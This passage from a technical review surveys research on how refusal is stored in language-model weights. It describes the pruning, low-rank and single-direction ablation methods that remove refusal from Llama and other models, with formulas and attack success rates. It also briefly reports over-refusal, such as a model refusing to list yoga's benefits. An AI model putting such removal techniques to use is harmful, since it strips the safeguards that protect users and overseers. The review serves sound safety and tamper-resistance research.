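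SNIP scores are more closely related to curvature. The average squared slope of a weight is a diagonal entry of the empirical Fisher matrix, and the average absolute slope can't exceed the square root of that entry. A weight that is nearly flat by this measure on the utility data therefore gets a low SNIP score too. But a weight can also get a low SNIP score without being nearly flat. If the slope is 100 on one utility example in 10,000 and zero on the rest, the average absolute slope is 0.01, but the average squared slope is 1. A sample of 128 examples would probably miss that one example.

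Many weights score high on both sets, because a model needs grammar to write a refusal. Wei and colleagues handled this overlap by set difference. In each row of a weight matrix, they listed the top-scoring weights for safety, crossed out any that were also top-scoring for utility, and set those left on the list to zero. For example, if 60 of a row's top 100 weights for safety were also in its top 100 for utility, they would set the other 40 to zero. They used SNIP because it had worked slightly better than Wanda in early trials.

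### Scoring output directions

Their third method, ActSVD, looks for patterns that involve many weights at once. It runs the examples through the model, collects the outputs WX of a weight matrix W, and finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in those outputs. The calculation is a singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into independent components in order of size. If the columns of U are the top r directions, the best approximation to W that uses only r of them is

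Ŵ = UUᵀW

The matrix Π = UUᵀ is a projection that keeps the part of a vector along the chosen directions and discards the rest. Wei and colleagues use "rank" to mean a component of W whose output lies along one of these directions.

They computed one projection from refusals, Πˢ, and another from ordinary answers, Πᵘ. They then subtracted from W the matrix

ΔW = (I − Πᵘ)ΠˢW

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. Reading from right to left, W produces an output, Πˢ keeps the part along directions that refusals use heavily, and I − Πᵘ strips out any part along directions that ordinary answers use heavily. The remainder is what the edit takes away.

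### The results on Llama-2

Wei and colleagues tested refusal on 100 other harmful instructions. In the standard condition, the model received its usual system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer. In a harsher condition, they left out the system prompt and added an adversarial suffix, a string of odd-looking text that an optimization procedure had found to weaken refusal. For utility, they averaged accuracy over six tests of reading, common sense and science. The unmodified 7B model scored 0.58 and refused essentially everything under standard prompting. These are some of the results after removal:

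| Model | Part removed | Attack success, standard prompt | Attack success, adversarial suffix | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.86% of weights | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| 7B | 2.41% of weights | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| 7B | At most 6 of 4,096 ranks per matrix | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| 13B | 0.53% of weights | 0.13 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 13B | 1.72% of weights | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| 13B | At most 120 of 5,120 ranks per matrix | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
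| 13B | At most 120 of 5,120 ranks per matrix, chosen differently | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

The paper's figures, about 3% of weights or 2.5% of ranks, are upper limits on how much the researchers had to remove. In a model with 7 billion weights, 3% is still about 200 million.

Isolating the safety weights turned out to be essential. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the highest safety scores, including those that utility also needs, the 7B model's accuracy fell to about 0.35. Removing only the top safety rank from each matrix cut it to 0.38. Three of the six tests offer two possible answers and three offer four, so guessing would score about 0.375. These models had lost everything the tests measure. They had also stopped refusing, but this is weak evidence that they complied, because Wei and colleagues counted any reply without stock refusal phrases as a successful attack, even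 gibberish.

The unmodified 7B model's accuracy of 0.58 is only about 0.2 above guessing, so the sparse edit that raised attack success to 0.92 removed about a third of the model's measurable ability, even though accuracy stayed above 0.5. The low-rank edit is much stronger evidence that refusal can be removed without harming other abilities, since accuracy remained at 0.58 with attack success at 0.71. In the 13B model, though, the low-rank edit either left most refusals in place under standard prompting or lowered accuracy a lot.

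Wei and colleagues got similar results when they scored weights using only the opening of each refusal, such as "I am sorry", which suggests that much of what they found concerns the decision to refuse rather than the explanation that follows. They also trained simple classifiers to tell harmful from harmless instructions using the output of a single attention head. The classifiers were more than 95% accurate for over half of the heads, yet removing the best-scoring heads was a less effective way to break refusal while preserving the model's accuracy. Information about harm is spread widely through the model, including in places that contribute little to refusal.

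Wei and colleagues also found that the overlap between safety and utility varies between kinds of layer, and that freezing the safety weights didn't reliably protect refusal during later fine-tuning.

### Sparse, low-rank and flat

A weight change is sparse if it alters few weights, which is not the same as being low-rank. Setting the diagonal of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix to zero alters only 0.02% of the entries, but the change usually has full rank. A rank-one change can alter all 16.8 million entries, for example by adding the same number to each. Wei and colleagues' low-rank edits probably altered almost every entry too.

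Flatness describes how a loss changes, and neither of the other properties guarantees it. In Wei and colleagues' control, removing the top safety rank was only a rank-one change to each matrix, but it destroyed the model. Researchers can remove refusal by changing a small part of the weights, but concluding that refusal lies along flat directions requires evidence about the loss, which these experiments provide only indirectly.

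One difficulty is that curvature describes small moves, whereas setting a weight to zero changes it by 100%. If the deleted 2.41% of weights were of typical size, deleting them moved the weight vector by about 16% of its length (the square root of 0.0241), compared with 1.3% for Huang and colleagues' long walk through flat directions in an image classifier. The quadratic approximation may fail badly over a move as large as 16%. A loss can rise steeply at first and then level off, so a small total increase doesn't prove that the curvature at the start was low. It does show that the model works about as well after the deletion, which is arguably more useful to someone worried about tampering.

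Accuracy is also a poor substitute for loss. On a multiple-choice question, it depends only on which answer the model ranks highest. If the probability of the correct answer falls from 90% to 60%, accuracy stays the same, but the loss on that answer rises by 0.41. A direction could therefore look flat on six benchmarks even though general loss rises quite steeply along it.

The case for flatness is stronger for the low-rank edit, because (I − Πᵘ) confines the change in a matrix's output to directions that ordinary answers seldom use. But the edit can still change the output on ordinary text. For example, say a matrix's outputs all point east on ordinary text and northeast during refusals. Πˢ turns an ordinary output one unit long into half a unit east plus half a unit north, I − Πᵘ removes the east part, and the edit subtracts the remaining half unit of north. The matrix's output on ordinary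 text now points partly south, though it had no north-south component before the edit.

That signal may have no effect on later layers, in which case the edit is harmless, or it may have a large effect. K-FAC would account for this through the matrix G, which measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in a layer's output. ActSVD has no equivalent, so it can identify output directions that ordinary text rarely uses but not whether changes along them are harmless. The unchanged accuracy of 0.58 suggests that such changes were mostly harmless in the 7B model.

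Comparing the flatness of these directions with that of others would also help, because most directions in a large network have low curvature and a random change of the same size might also do little damage. Wei and colleagues deleted weights at random in a separate experiment, and accuracy fell below 0.5 once they had deleted 10%, but that doesn't show how deleting a random 2 or 3% would compare. Karamat and Chamon (2026), in *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, repeated the localization on the same 7B model and again found refusal concentrated in a small share of the weights, but they too leave the comparison with random weights to future work.

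### A single direction in the activations

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, measured general loss directly. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In these models, each position in a text has a running vector, called the residual stream, that every layer takes as input and adds to. Arditi and colleagues averaged this vector over harmful requests and over harmless ones, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the difference to length one to get a direction in the activations, r̂.

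Removing the component of every residual vector along the direction r̂ nearly abolished refusal. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share of harmful requests that drew a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%. A separate classifier judged 97% of the replies safe before the removal and 15% after, so most of the new replies were harmful. Adding the direction instead caused refusals of harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

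A direction in the activations is a different kind of object from a weight direction, but here the two are closely connected. If a matrix W writes to the residual stream, replacing it with

W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

stops it from ever writing along r̂. The subtracted part is the column r̂ multiplied by the row r̂ᵀW, so it has rank one. Making this change to every matrix that writes to the stream, along with any constant terms those layers add, gives exactly the same outputs as erasing r̂ from the activations. All these rank-one changes together form a single weight direction. They usually alter almost every entry of the matrices involved, so the change isn't sparse. It is short, however. If r̂ is a typical direction among 4,096, the change to each matrix is only about 1.6% of that matrix's length.

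Arditi and colleagues compared each model's loss before and after the full change. On a sample of the Pile, a collection of mostly web text, the loss changed by at most 0.027, and in six of the 13 models it fell slightly. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct it rose by 0.014. Merullo and colleagues' edit of a different model added about 0.18. Arditi and colleagues' result is the best evidence so far that refusal can be removed along a direction that is nearly flat on general loss. Because they measured the full removal, it doesn't depend on extrapolating from a small step.

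The results are slightly less clear-cut on text the models wrote themselves. The researchers had each original model answer 100 harmless instructions and measured the changed model's loss on those answers. The loss rose in all 13 models, by between 0.003 and 0.068. It rose most in Yi-34B, from 0.191 to 0.259, an increase of more than a third. This test is closer to the behavioural loss because it compares the changed model with the original.

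Benchmark results were similar. Most scores changed by about a point, with a few exceptions, such as Qwen-7B's drop from 48.1% to 41.8% on school maths. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell in every model, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Many of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct rejected the premise, while the changed model offered possible motives for the cover-up.

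The effect on harmless text is small partly because of how Arditi and colleagues chose the direction. They calculated many candidates, from different layers and positions, and discarded any that changed the model's predictions on harmless requests too much. They describe the work as an existence proof. It shows that refusal can be removed from each of these models with little effect on harmless text, but gives little evidence about whether a typical way of removing it would have such a small effect.

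The researchers also tried subtracting a fixed amount of r̂ from every residual vector at one layer, which is equivalent to changing a constant term in the weights. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this suppressed refusal as well as erasing the component along r̂ did, but it raised the loss on web text by 0.121, almost nine times as much. They suggest that erasing the component leaves the activations for harmless requests roughly where they were, whereas subtracting a fixed amount pushes them outside their usual range. Refusal therefore has no single curvature, because different weight changes can remove it and the same general loss is much flatter along some of them than others.

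The direction also does not show which weights store refusal. Base models, before any chat or safety training, already represented harmful and harmless requests differently along the same direction. Arditi and colleagues infer that safety training connects refusal to a signal that pretraining had produced. Blocking that signal disrupts refusal, but the weights that produce it may have formed before the model learned to refuse.

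The change also left some capacity to refuse. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the edited Llama-2 70B model had an attack success rate of 62.9% without its system prompt and 4.4% with it. The system prompt made little difference in Qwen models. Llama-2's low rate with the prompt suggests that written instructions can still produce refusals when the usual signal is missing.

Later work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two findings of this kind. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for recognising harm from one for refusing, so a model may still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares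 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals of tasks the model cannot do, and finds that each has its own direction. Adding any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, but erasing one left other components of refusal in place.

Researchers still use the original method on newer models. For example, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) calculates refusal directions for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B by subtracting averages in the same way.

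### Refusal as a yes-or-no decision

Li and Kim (2024) argue in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* (accepted at ICLR 2026) that refusal should need only a small number of a model's components, because deciding whether to refuse is a yes-or-no classification. A model that can answer a harmful request already has the knowledge and reasoning to do so. Safety training only has to teach it to choose between fulfilling and refusing the request, and to give it a few stock refusals.

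To test their hypothesis, Li and Kim trained several Llama models to follow instructions, and then trained copies of them to refuse as well. They took a harmful request and added either the start of a refusal or the start of a helpful answer. The internal signals for the bare request were closer to those for the refusal version in the models trained to refuse, and closer to those for the helpful version in the others. Li and Kim consider this necessary but insufficient evidence for their hypothesis. A complicated refusal mechanism would also produce this pattern.

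*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) supports a weaker version of the idea. It finds that superficial knowledge makes up a large part of what alignment training adds, but that alignment also depends on deeper knowledge related to reasoning and the use of context.

Li and Kim's removal experiment resembles Wei and colleagues', except that it removes whole units with all their weights. They scored each unit by how much its activity varies, multiplied by the squared size of its outgoing weights, and compared the scores on refusals and on ordinary answers. They classified 1.3% of the units in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 1.4% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct as critical for safety alone. Removing them had these effects:

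| Measure | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success with system prompt | 3% → 19% | 2% → 80% |
| Attack success without system prompt | 18% → 84% | 29% → 93% |
| Mean accuracy on six tests | 58.3% → 56.9% | 61.2% → 57.6% |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 6.49 → 6.76 | 7.74 → 9.06 |

The perplexities can be used to check for flatness. They correspond to a rise in average loss of about 0.04 in Llama-2 and 0.16 in Llama-3. The Llama-3 increase is about 11 times what Arditi and colleagues measured on web text after erasing the refusal direction from the same model, although the two groups used different text. Removing a small group of units that refusal needs evidently does not move the model along a flat direction.

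Li and Kim also removed units that scored low for both safety and utility, which they call redundant. Removing 14.8% of the units in Llama-2 added about 0.25 to the loss, and removing 6.6% in Llama-3 added about 0.10. Per unit removed, the safety-critical units raised the general loss nearly twice as much as the redundant ones in Llama-2 and nearly eight times as much in Llama-3. The comparison is crude, because the increases from removing several units don't simply add up. Still, it suggests that removing the units refusal depends on raises the loss less than removing most units, but more than removing the redundant ones.

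The 1.3% figure also depends on how the set of units is defined. Li and Kim looked for the largest set whose removal weakens safety while leaving utility roughly steady, so the small loss of accuracy is partly a result of how they chose the units. An earlier method they tested for comparison is designed to find the smallest set whose removal noticeably weakens safety, and it selects 0.4% of the neurons in the same Llama-2 model. Another selects whole consecutive layers, which hold about 28% of the parameters. In Li and Kim's classification, about 71% of Llama-2's units contribute to both safety and utility. A model may need many weights to refuse, even if deleting a few is enough to stop it from refusing.

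Li and Kim then compared Llama-2-7B-Chat with the pretrained model it was built from to see where the safety-critical units had come from. Units that had contributed to general ability accounted for 1.14 of the 1.3 percentage points, and most of the redundant units stayed redundant. This suggests that safety training didn't store refusal mainly in capacity the model wasn't using, since most of the safety-critical units would then have been redundant beforehand. In a separate experiment, they taught a pretrained model to follow instructions by training only its redundant units. Spare capacity can therefore hold new behaviour, though Llama-2's actual training seems to have left most of it unused.

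## Can the weights behind refusal be separated from general ability?

Wei and colleagues could remove refusal from Llama-2 without badly damaging its general ability only after excluding the weights that ordinary answers also need. Li and Kim found that most of the same model's safety-critical units had contributed to general ability before safety training. Refusal evidently relies on many of the same parts of the model as its other abilities. Some researchers even argue that no distinct safety region exists. If every weight change that weakens refusal also damages other abilities, then refusal can't lie along directions in which general loss is flat.

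### Overlap in a finished model

Wei and colleagues measured the overlap in Llama-2-7B-chat in two ways. For single weights they used the Jaccard index, which is the number of weights on both of two lists divided by the number on at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Wei and colleagues used SNIP scores to rank weights by their importance for safety and for utility, then measured the overlap between the top 5% of each ranking with the Jaccard index. The index divides the number of weights in both lists by the number in at least one, so two lists of 100 weights with 60 in common score 60/140, or about 0.43. Two random lists that each held 5% of the weights would score about 0.026. The overlap was large in some layers, and it was lower in MLP layers than in attention layers.

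Their other measure compares subspaces. A subspace is everything that combinations of some chosen directions can reach, as combinations of two directions can reach any point on a plane. For each weight matrix, ActSVD gives the 100 main output directions for refusals, Uˢ, and the 100 main ones for ordinary answers, Uᵘ. Their similarity is

φ = ‖(Uᵘ)ᵀUˢ‖² / 100

where the double bars and the square mean adding up the squares of all the entries. The score is 1 if the two subspaces are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Two random 100-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space score about 0.024 on average. This measure was also lower in MLP layers, so Wei and colleagues suggest that MLP layers keep the two behaviours further apart.

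*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) reports a similar overlap for whole neurons, with those that rank high for safety also tending to rank high for helpfulness. When the researchers copied the activity of the shared neurons from a model trained for helpfulness into one trained for safety, the second model became more helpful and less safe. The same neurons seem to serve both purposes through different patterns of activity.

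### Is there a safety subspace in the alignment update?

Some defences against harmful fine-tuning rely on a subspace that matters especially for safety, including the one that Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether such a subspace exists. They looked for it in the change that alignment training had made to the weights:

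Δ_A = W_aligned − W_base

They did this for Llama-2 7B, Llama-3.2 1B, and Qwen-2.5 1.5B, 3B and 7B. A singular value decomposition of Δ_A gives the output directions along which alignment changed each matrix most. If the columns of U_k are the top k of these directions, the projection P_k = U_kU_kᵀ keeps the part of any other weight change that lies along them.

They then fine-tuned each aligned model on either 20,000 maths problems or 4,000 harmful answers. If Δ_T is the weight change from this fine-tuning, they could add back only part of it:

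W_parallel = W_aligned + P_kΔ_T

W_orthogonal = W_aligned + (I − P_k)Δ_T

The parallel version keeps only the part inside the candidate safety subspace, and the orthogonal version keeps only the part outside it. If the subspace were specific to safety, the parallel version should preserve most of the effect of the harmful training and little of the effect of the maths training.

One random control used k directions picked at random from all those in the decomposition of Δ_A, and the other used the top k directions of a random matrix. Ponkshe and colleagues measured utility as accuracy on GSM8K, and measured harmfulness by having GPT-4o-mini rate replies to harmful requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

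Both kinds of fine-tuning update were spread evenly over the directions. Half of the directions held about half of an update's squared length, whether those directions came from alignment or from a control. The effects on behaviour were less even. The table shows how much of the full effect of fine-tuning remained when the researchers kept half of the directions. The "random" columns average the two controls.

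| Model | Maths gain kept, alignment directions | Maths gain kept, random | Rise in harmfulness kept, alignment directions | Rise in harmfulness kept, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 39% |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 25% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 29% | 7% | 44% | 25% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 52% | 41% | 56% | 44% |
| Llama-2 7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 23% |

The alignment directions beat the random ones for both kinds of training in all five models. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training has a large effect along these directions, and that the directions have no special connection to safety.

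The first half of that conclusion looks right, but the second half is less secure. In three of the models (the two smaller Qwens and Llama-2), the advantage over random directions was at least twice as large for harmfulness as for maths. This is only weak evidence, because the maths scores have two decimal places and some of the gains are tiny. In Qwen-2.5 7B, for example, a difference of 0.01 in accuracy is 14% of the gain. Still, the figures don't show that the two effects are equal.

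Ponkshe and colleagues also tried removing the subspace. They fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful answers, which raised Llama-2's maths accuracy from 20% to 30% and its harmfulness from 1.74 to 3.08. A useful filter would undo the rise in harmfulness and keep the gain in maths, but removing the alignment directions reduced both. It lowered maths accuracy more than removing random directions did, and reduced harmfulness at about the same rate.

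These results held up under several checks. Accuracy on MMLU stayed within about a point in the two Qwen models tested, so the changes in harmfulness don't reflect a general loss of ability. The same models rarely refused harmless requests. Neither projecting one layer at a time nor switching to direct preference optimization, a training method that uses pairs of better and worse replies, separated safety from maths.

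### Which updates resemble each other?

A safety subspace might also exist outside the main alignment directions, so Ponkshe and colleagues compared the updates with one another. Their measure, mode subspace overlap, is Wei and colleagues' φ with a variable number of directions. For each update, they take as many directions as it needs to account for a chosen share of its squared length, then divide the overlap by the smaller of the two numbers of directions. The score expected by chance is the larger number divided by the dimension of the space. This baseline matters because large subspaces overlap a lot by chance. For example, two planes at right angles in three-dimensional space share a line and score 0.5, which is below the average of 0.67 for two random planes.

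Alignment makes a model safer and harmful fine-tuning makes it less safe, so if both worked through a safety subspace, their weight updates should overlap strongly. Every pair of updates overlapped more than expected by chance, but the alignment and harmful updates were not the most similar pair in any layer of any model. The maths and harmful updates were more alike.

A simpler explanation for that result is that updates with the same starting point and training settings might look alike regardless of what the model learns. The maths and harmful updates both started from the same aligned model and used the same settings, whereas the alignment update had a different starting point and came from a much longer training process run by Meta or Alibaba.

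This explanation fails for a second set of models, which Ponkshe and colleagues made by training the base models only on safe replies. In these models, the maths update most resembled the safety update, even though maths and harmful training again had the same starting point. But the safety update produced little refusal, so it isn't a good guide to which weights are behind refusal. The safety-trained Llama-2 scored 3.54 for harmfulness, compared with 4.27 for the base model and 1.74 for Meta's chat version.

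### Comparing supposed safety components with random ones

The projection experiments concern new training, but two studies from 2026 change existing weights directly. They also compare targeted changes with random ones, which the removal experiments described earlier did not do.

In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied LLaVA-v1.6-13B, a model that answers questions about images. They ran it on matched harmful and harmless inputs, copied the activity of one component at a time from the harmless run into the harmful one, and measured how far each change shifted the model between words that open a refusal and words that open a helpful answer. They called the 30 components with the largest effects safety-critical. Then they pruned half the weights in those components and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge the replies, so that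 gibberish didn't count as either refusal or compliance.

| Part pruned to 50% | Genuine refusals | Incoherent replies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.0% | 0.0% |
| 30 safety-critical components | 32.5% | 2.1% |
| 30 random components (mean of 10 trials) | 32.6% | 2.2% |
| The 51 other components | 27.7% | 12.6% |

Pruning the safety-critical components damaged refusal no more than pruning random ones. Elluru and colleagues conclude that refusal relies on a distributed pathway through the middle layers.

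The experiment is a weak test of whether a few weights matter, though. Each component is an entire attention or MLP block, or the projector that passes image information to the language model. Even if refusal depended on a few weights inside a block, Wanda pruning might well keep them, because it deletes the half with the lowest scores. The random sets also overlapped with the safety-critical one, since 30 components chosen at random from the 81 would include about 11 of the safety-critical ones. The model refused only 39% of harmful requests before pruning, which left little room for refusal to fall.

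In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) worked at a finer scale, with individual rows of weight matrices. Each row produces one output number. They tested selectors, which are methods for scoring parts of a model by importance, by zeroing the rows selected. Their experiment installs refusal instead of removing it. For each row, they estimated how strongly it pushed the model towards a compliant opening on harmful prompts, subtracted the same estimate for matched harmless prompts, and lowered the score if the row mattered for predicting ordinary text. They then zeroed the top-scoring rows.

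They used two attribution methods, which trace an output back through the network to the parts that produced it. One is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), and the other is integrated gradients (IG). As a control for LRP, they deleted the same number of rows in each layer but chose the rows at random. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the refusal rates on harmful requests were:

| Subject | LRP rows deleted | Random rows deleted, same layers |
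|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81% | 27% |
| Crime | 93% | 26% |
| Adult content | 50% | 4% |
| Medical | 77% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 56% | 0.5% |

The unedited model refused 49% of the hate requests, so deleting random rows reduced refusal of these requests. This is good evidence that the particular rows matter, not only the layers they are in.

The edits damaged general ability, so they aren't evidence that the weights behind refusal can be cleanly separated from it. The hate and crime edits deleted only 1 or 2% of rows but lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 22 to 34 percentage points. On a test of harmless requests that sound harmful, wrongful refusals rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. The medical and legal edits needed up to 10% of the rows, and GSM8K accuracy fell to zero. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by only 2 to 4 points for hate and crime, so a fairly small change in average loss again accompanied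 a large loss of ability.

Eswar and colleagues also found that the top 1% of rows picked by LRP and by IG had a Jaccard index of only 3 to 6%, yet deleting either set caused refusal. Different edits can therefore have the same effect. The researchers say they tested whether deleting a set of rows is sufficient to cause refusal, not whether it is necessary. Since the deleted rows favour compliance, the experiment also doesn't locate the weights that produce refusals.

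About 78% of LRP's top rows were in the MLP matrices that receive incoming signals. This concentration is modest because those matrices contain two thirds of the model's rows, so it seems to give only weak support to Wei and colleagues' finding about MLP layers.

### Do different harmful examples pick out the same weights?

If a safety region is a real feature of a model, it shouldn't depend much on which harmful requests researchers use to find it. Li, Su and colleagues tested this in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) by running four published methods on ten sets of examples each. They measured overlap as the number of weights that appeared in all ten results divided by the number that appeared in at least one. The overlap was between 0.28 and 0.72 in most cases, and it fell when they removed weights that also served utility. For SNIP on Llama-2-7B-chat,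 it fell from 0.29 to 0.18. They could not reproduce the results of one method, which selects whole layers.

A score of 0.18 means that at least 18% of every list appeared on all ten lists, whereas ten random selections of 1% of the weights would share almost no weights. Li and colleagues call this overlap low to moderate and conclude that the methods don't find a stable region. But agreement across all ten lists is a demanding standard, and the result is compatible with a stable core surrounded by weights that vary with the examples. With SNIP and Wanda, lists for similar kinds of harm overlapped more than lists for dissimilar kinds. Li and colleagues did not test whether deleting only the core would remove refusal.

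Agreement between lists doesn't reliably show that they are correct, because a method can give the same wrong answer every time. In Eswar and colleagues' tests on ordinary text, a version of Wanda that scores whole rows ranked them almost identically from 8 samples and from 128. Yet deleting the 30% of rows that it ranked least important in Llama-3.1-8B raised perplexity to about 360,000. With a combination of LRP and IG, which was less consistent, perplexity rose to 66. Two very different lists can also both work, as the lists from LRP and IG did.

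### Two different claims about separation

Suppose that refusal relies heavily on 1,000 weights, and that 700 of them are also among the 1,000 most important for general ability. Deleting the other 300 refusal weights might stop the model from refusing with little effect on anything else, even though the Jaccard index of the two sets is 700/1,300, or 0.54, which suggests strong entanglement.

Wei and colleagues looked for those 300 weights, while Ponkshe and colleagues tested the much broader subspaces that alignment changed most. Wei and colleagues' best low-rank edit removed at most 6 of 4,096 ranks per matrix. In a matrix that size, the smallest subspace that Ponkshe and colleagues tested, 1%, has 40 directions, and a 50% subspace has 2,048. At 1%, so little of the harmful update remained that Llama-2's harmfulness rose only from 1.74 to 1.81. The overlap scores are no more sensitive,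 because two 100-dimensional subspaces that share 99 directions and differ completely in the last score 0.99, even if that direction controls refusal.

The main alignment directions also might not include the ones that matter most for refusal. The decomposition ranks directions by how much training changed the weights, and alignment also teaches a model to follow instructions, keep to a chat format and adopt a certain tone. Refusal may have needed only a small change because, as Arditi and colleagues found, base models already distinguish harmful from harmless requests. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) also reports that in four Qwen3 base models, a neuron linked to refusal already responded differently to the two kinds of request. Subtracting the base weights from the aligned weights removes whatever the two models have in common, including the parts that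 already distinguish these requests.

Ponkshe and colleagues accept that researchers can find directions that control refusal in a particular model. They reject the stronger claim that there is a stable subspace for safety alone, and the evidence supports them on this. The weaker claim is enough for flatness, which requires only a weight change that removes refusal and barely affects general loss, such as Arditi and colleagues' edit.

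Other researchers try to work around this entanglement. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) rewrites the weights in new coordinates in which safety and new tasks are easier to keep apart. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal signals as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The paper proves that if each feature has a single meaning, this method can recover the safety subspace as accurately as desired, while searching the original signals directly always leaves some error. Training in the resulting subspace changed only 0.2% of the parameters and gave safety rates of up to 99.6%. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) estimates which directions general ability depends on and trains safety at right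 angles to them. These methods suggest that developers could build models in which safety is easier to separate, but they don't show how existing models store refusal.

### An experiment that could decide

Both groups used Llama-2-7B-chat, so researchers could combine their methods on that model. They would take Wei and colleagues' low-rank edit, ΔW, and split it using Ponkshe and colleagues' projection:

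ΔW = P_kΔW + (I − P_k)ΔW

They would then remove each part separately, with k ranging from a few to half the directions, and compare the results with random edits of the same rank and size in the same matrices. They would need to measure loss on ordinary text as well as benchmark accuracy, and count only coherent harmful answers as successful attacks.

If refusal has no separable part, neither piece of the edit should break refusal without raising general loss. If it does, at least one piece should break refusal while barely changing general loss, and the random edits should not. A successful piece outside the main alignment directions would mean that Ponkshe and colleagues searched the wrong subspaces. A successful piece inside them, even for small k, would mean that their subspaces contained the relevant directions but were too broad to show that refusal was separable.

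A further test would block weight changes only along the directions of ΔW during fine-tuning on maths and on harmful answers. This might not protect refusal, even if deleting the same directions removes it, because training could make the model comply by changing other weights.

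## Is refusal itself flat or sharp in the weights?

Arditi and colleagues removed refusal by changing each edited matrix by about 1.6% of its norm. A random change more than ten times as large can leave refusal intact. So refusal is flat along most weight directions and very sharp along a few. Whether it is flat or sharp also depends on which loss researchers measure.

### Random changes and the safety basin

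In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of four open chat models in random directions. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and came from the Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna families. They scaled each direction so that its norm in each layer matched the norm of that layer's weights, then added α times the direction to the model, so α = 0.1 moves each layer by 10% of its norm. They varied α from −0.5 to 0.5 in steps and gave the model 80 harmful requests at each step.

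All four models kept refusing while α was small, and then attack success rose almost in a single step. Peng and colleagues use the term "safety basin" for the region where refusal survives. The basin can be asymmetrical. Along one random direction, Llama-2 still refused to write a tutorial on creating viruses at α = 0.25 but offered guidelines at α = −0.25. At ±0.5 it produced only nonsense, which counted as a successful attack because it contained no stock refusal phrase. Nonsense replies don't explain the whole effect, because perplexity on ordinary chat prompts stayed low until α passed 0.4 in either direction, and the basin had a similar shape when a safety classifier judged the replies instead.

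The basin depends on the requests as well as the weights. Peng and colleagues also tried six jailbreak prompts that attackers had tailored to Llama-2. The original model complied with four of them, but some slightly perturbed versions of it complied with far fewer. Small random weight changes that don't affect ordinary refusals can therefore change how the model responds to a jailbreak, although six prompts is a very small sample.

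To compare models, Peng and colleagues define a score called VISAGE:

VISAGE = average of [100 − S(α)], for α drawn evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, where S(α) < 100

S(α) is the attack success rate in percent, so a high VISAGE score means that the perturbed models still refuse most requests. The condition S(α) < 100 excludes points where refusal has failed completely. Taken literally, this makes VISAGE a measure of the basin's depth and not its width. Suppose attack success is 0% for α between −0.2 and 0.2 and 100% everywhere else. The score would be 100, even if the basin were twice as wide. If the average included the failed points, the score would be 40 for the narrower basin and 80 for the wider one. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and leave a measure of width to future work.

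Llama-2-7B-chat scored 85.3 with its default system prompt. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 90.4 with the same prompt and 81.1 with none. An early Mistral model dropped from 74.1 to 20.8 without its system prompt, so the score depends on the system prompt as well as the weights.

Peng and colleagues propose VISAGE as a forecast of how easily fine-tuning will break a model's refusals. Their evidence is thin, a small gap between only two models. After training on 10 harmful examples, attack success was 85% in Llama-2 and 89% in Vicuna, which had the lower VISAGE score. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, compute the score from 100 random directions instead of the original three. They get 78.5 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 67.7 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but they choose the range of α separately for each model, so the two scores aren't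 directly comparable.

### Most directions and the worst ones

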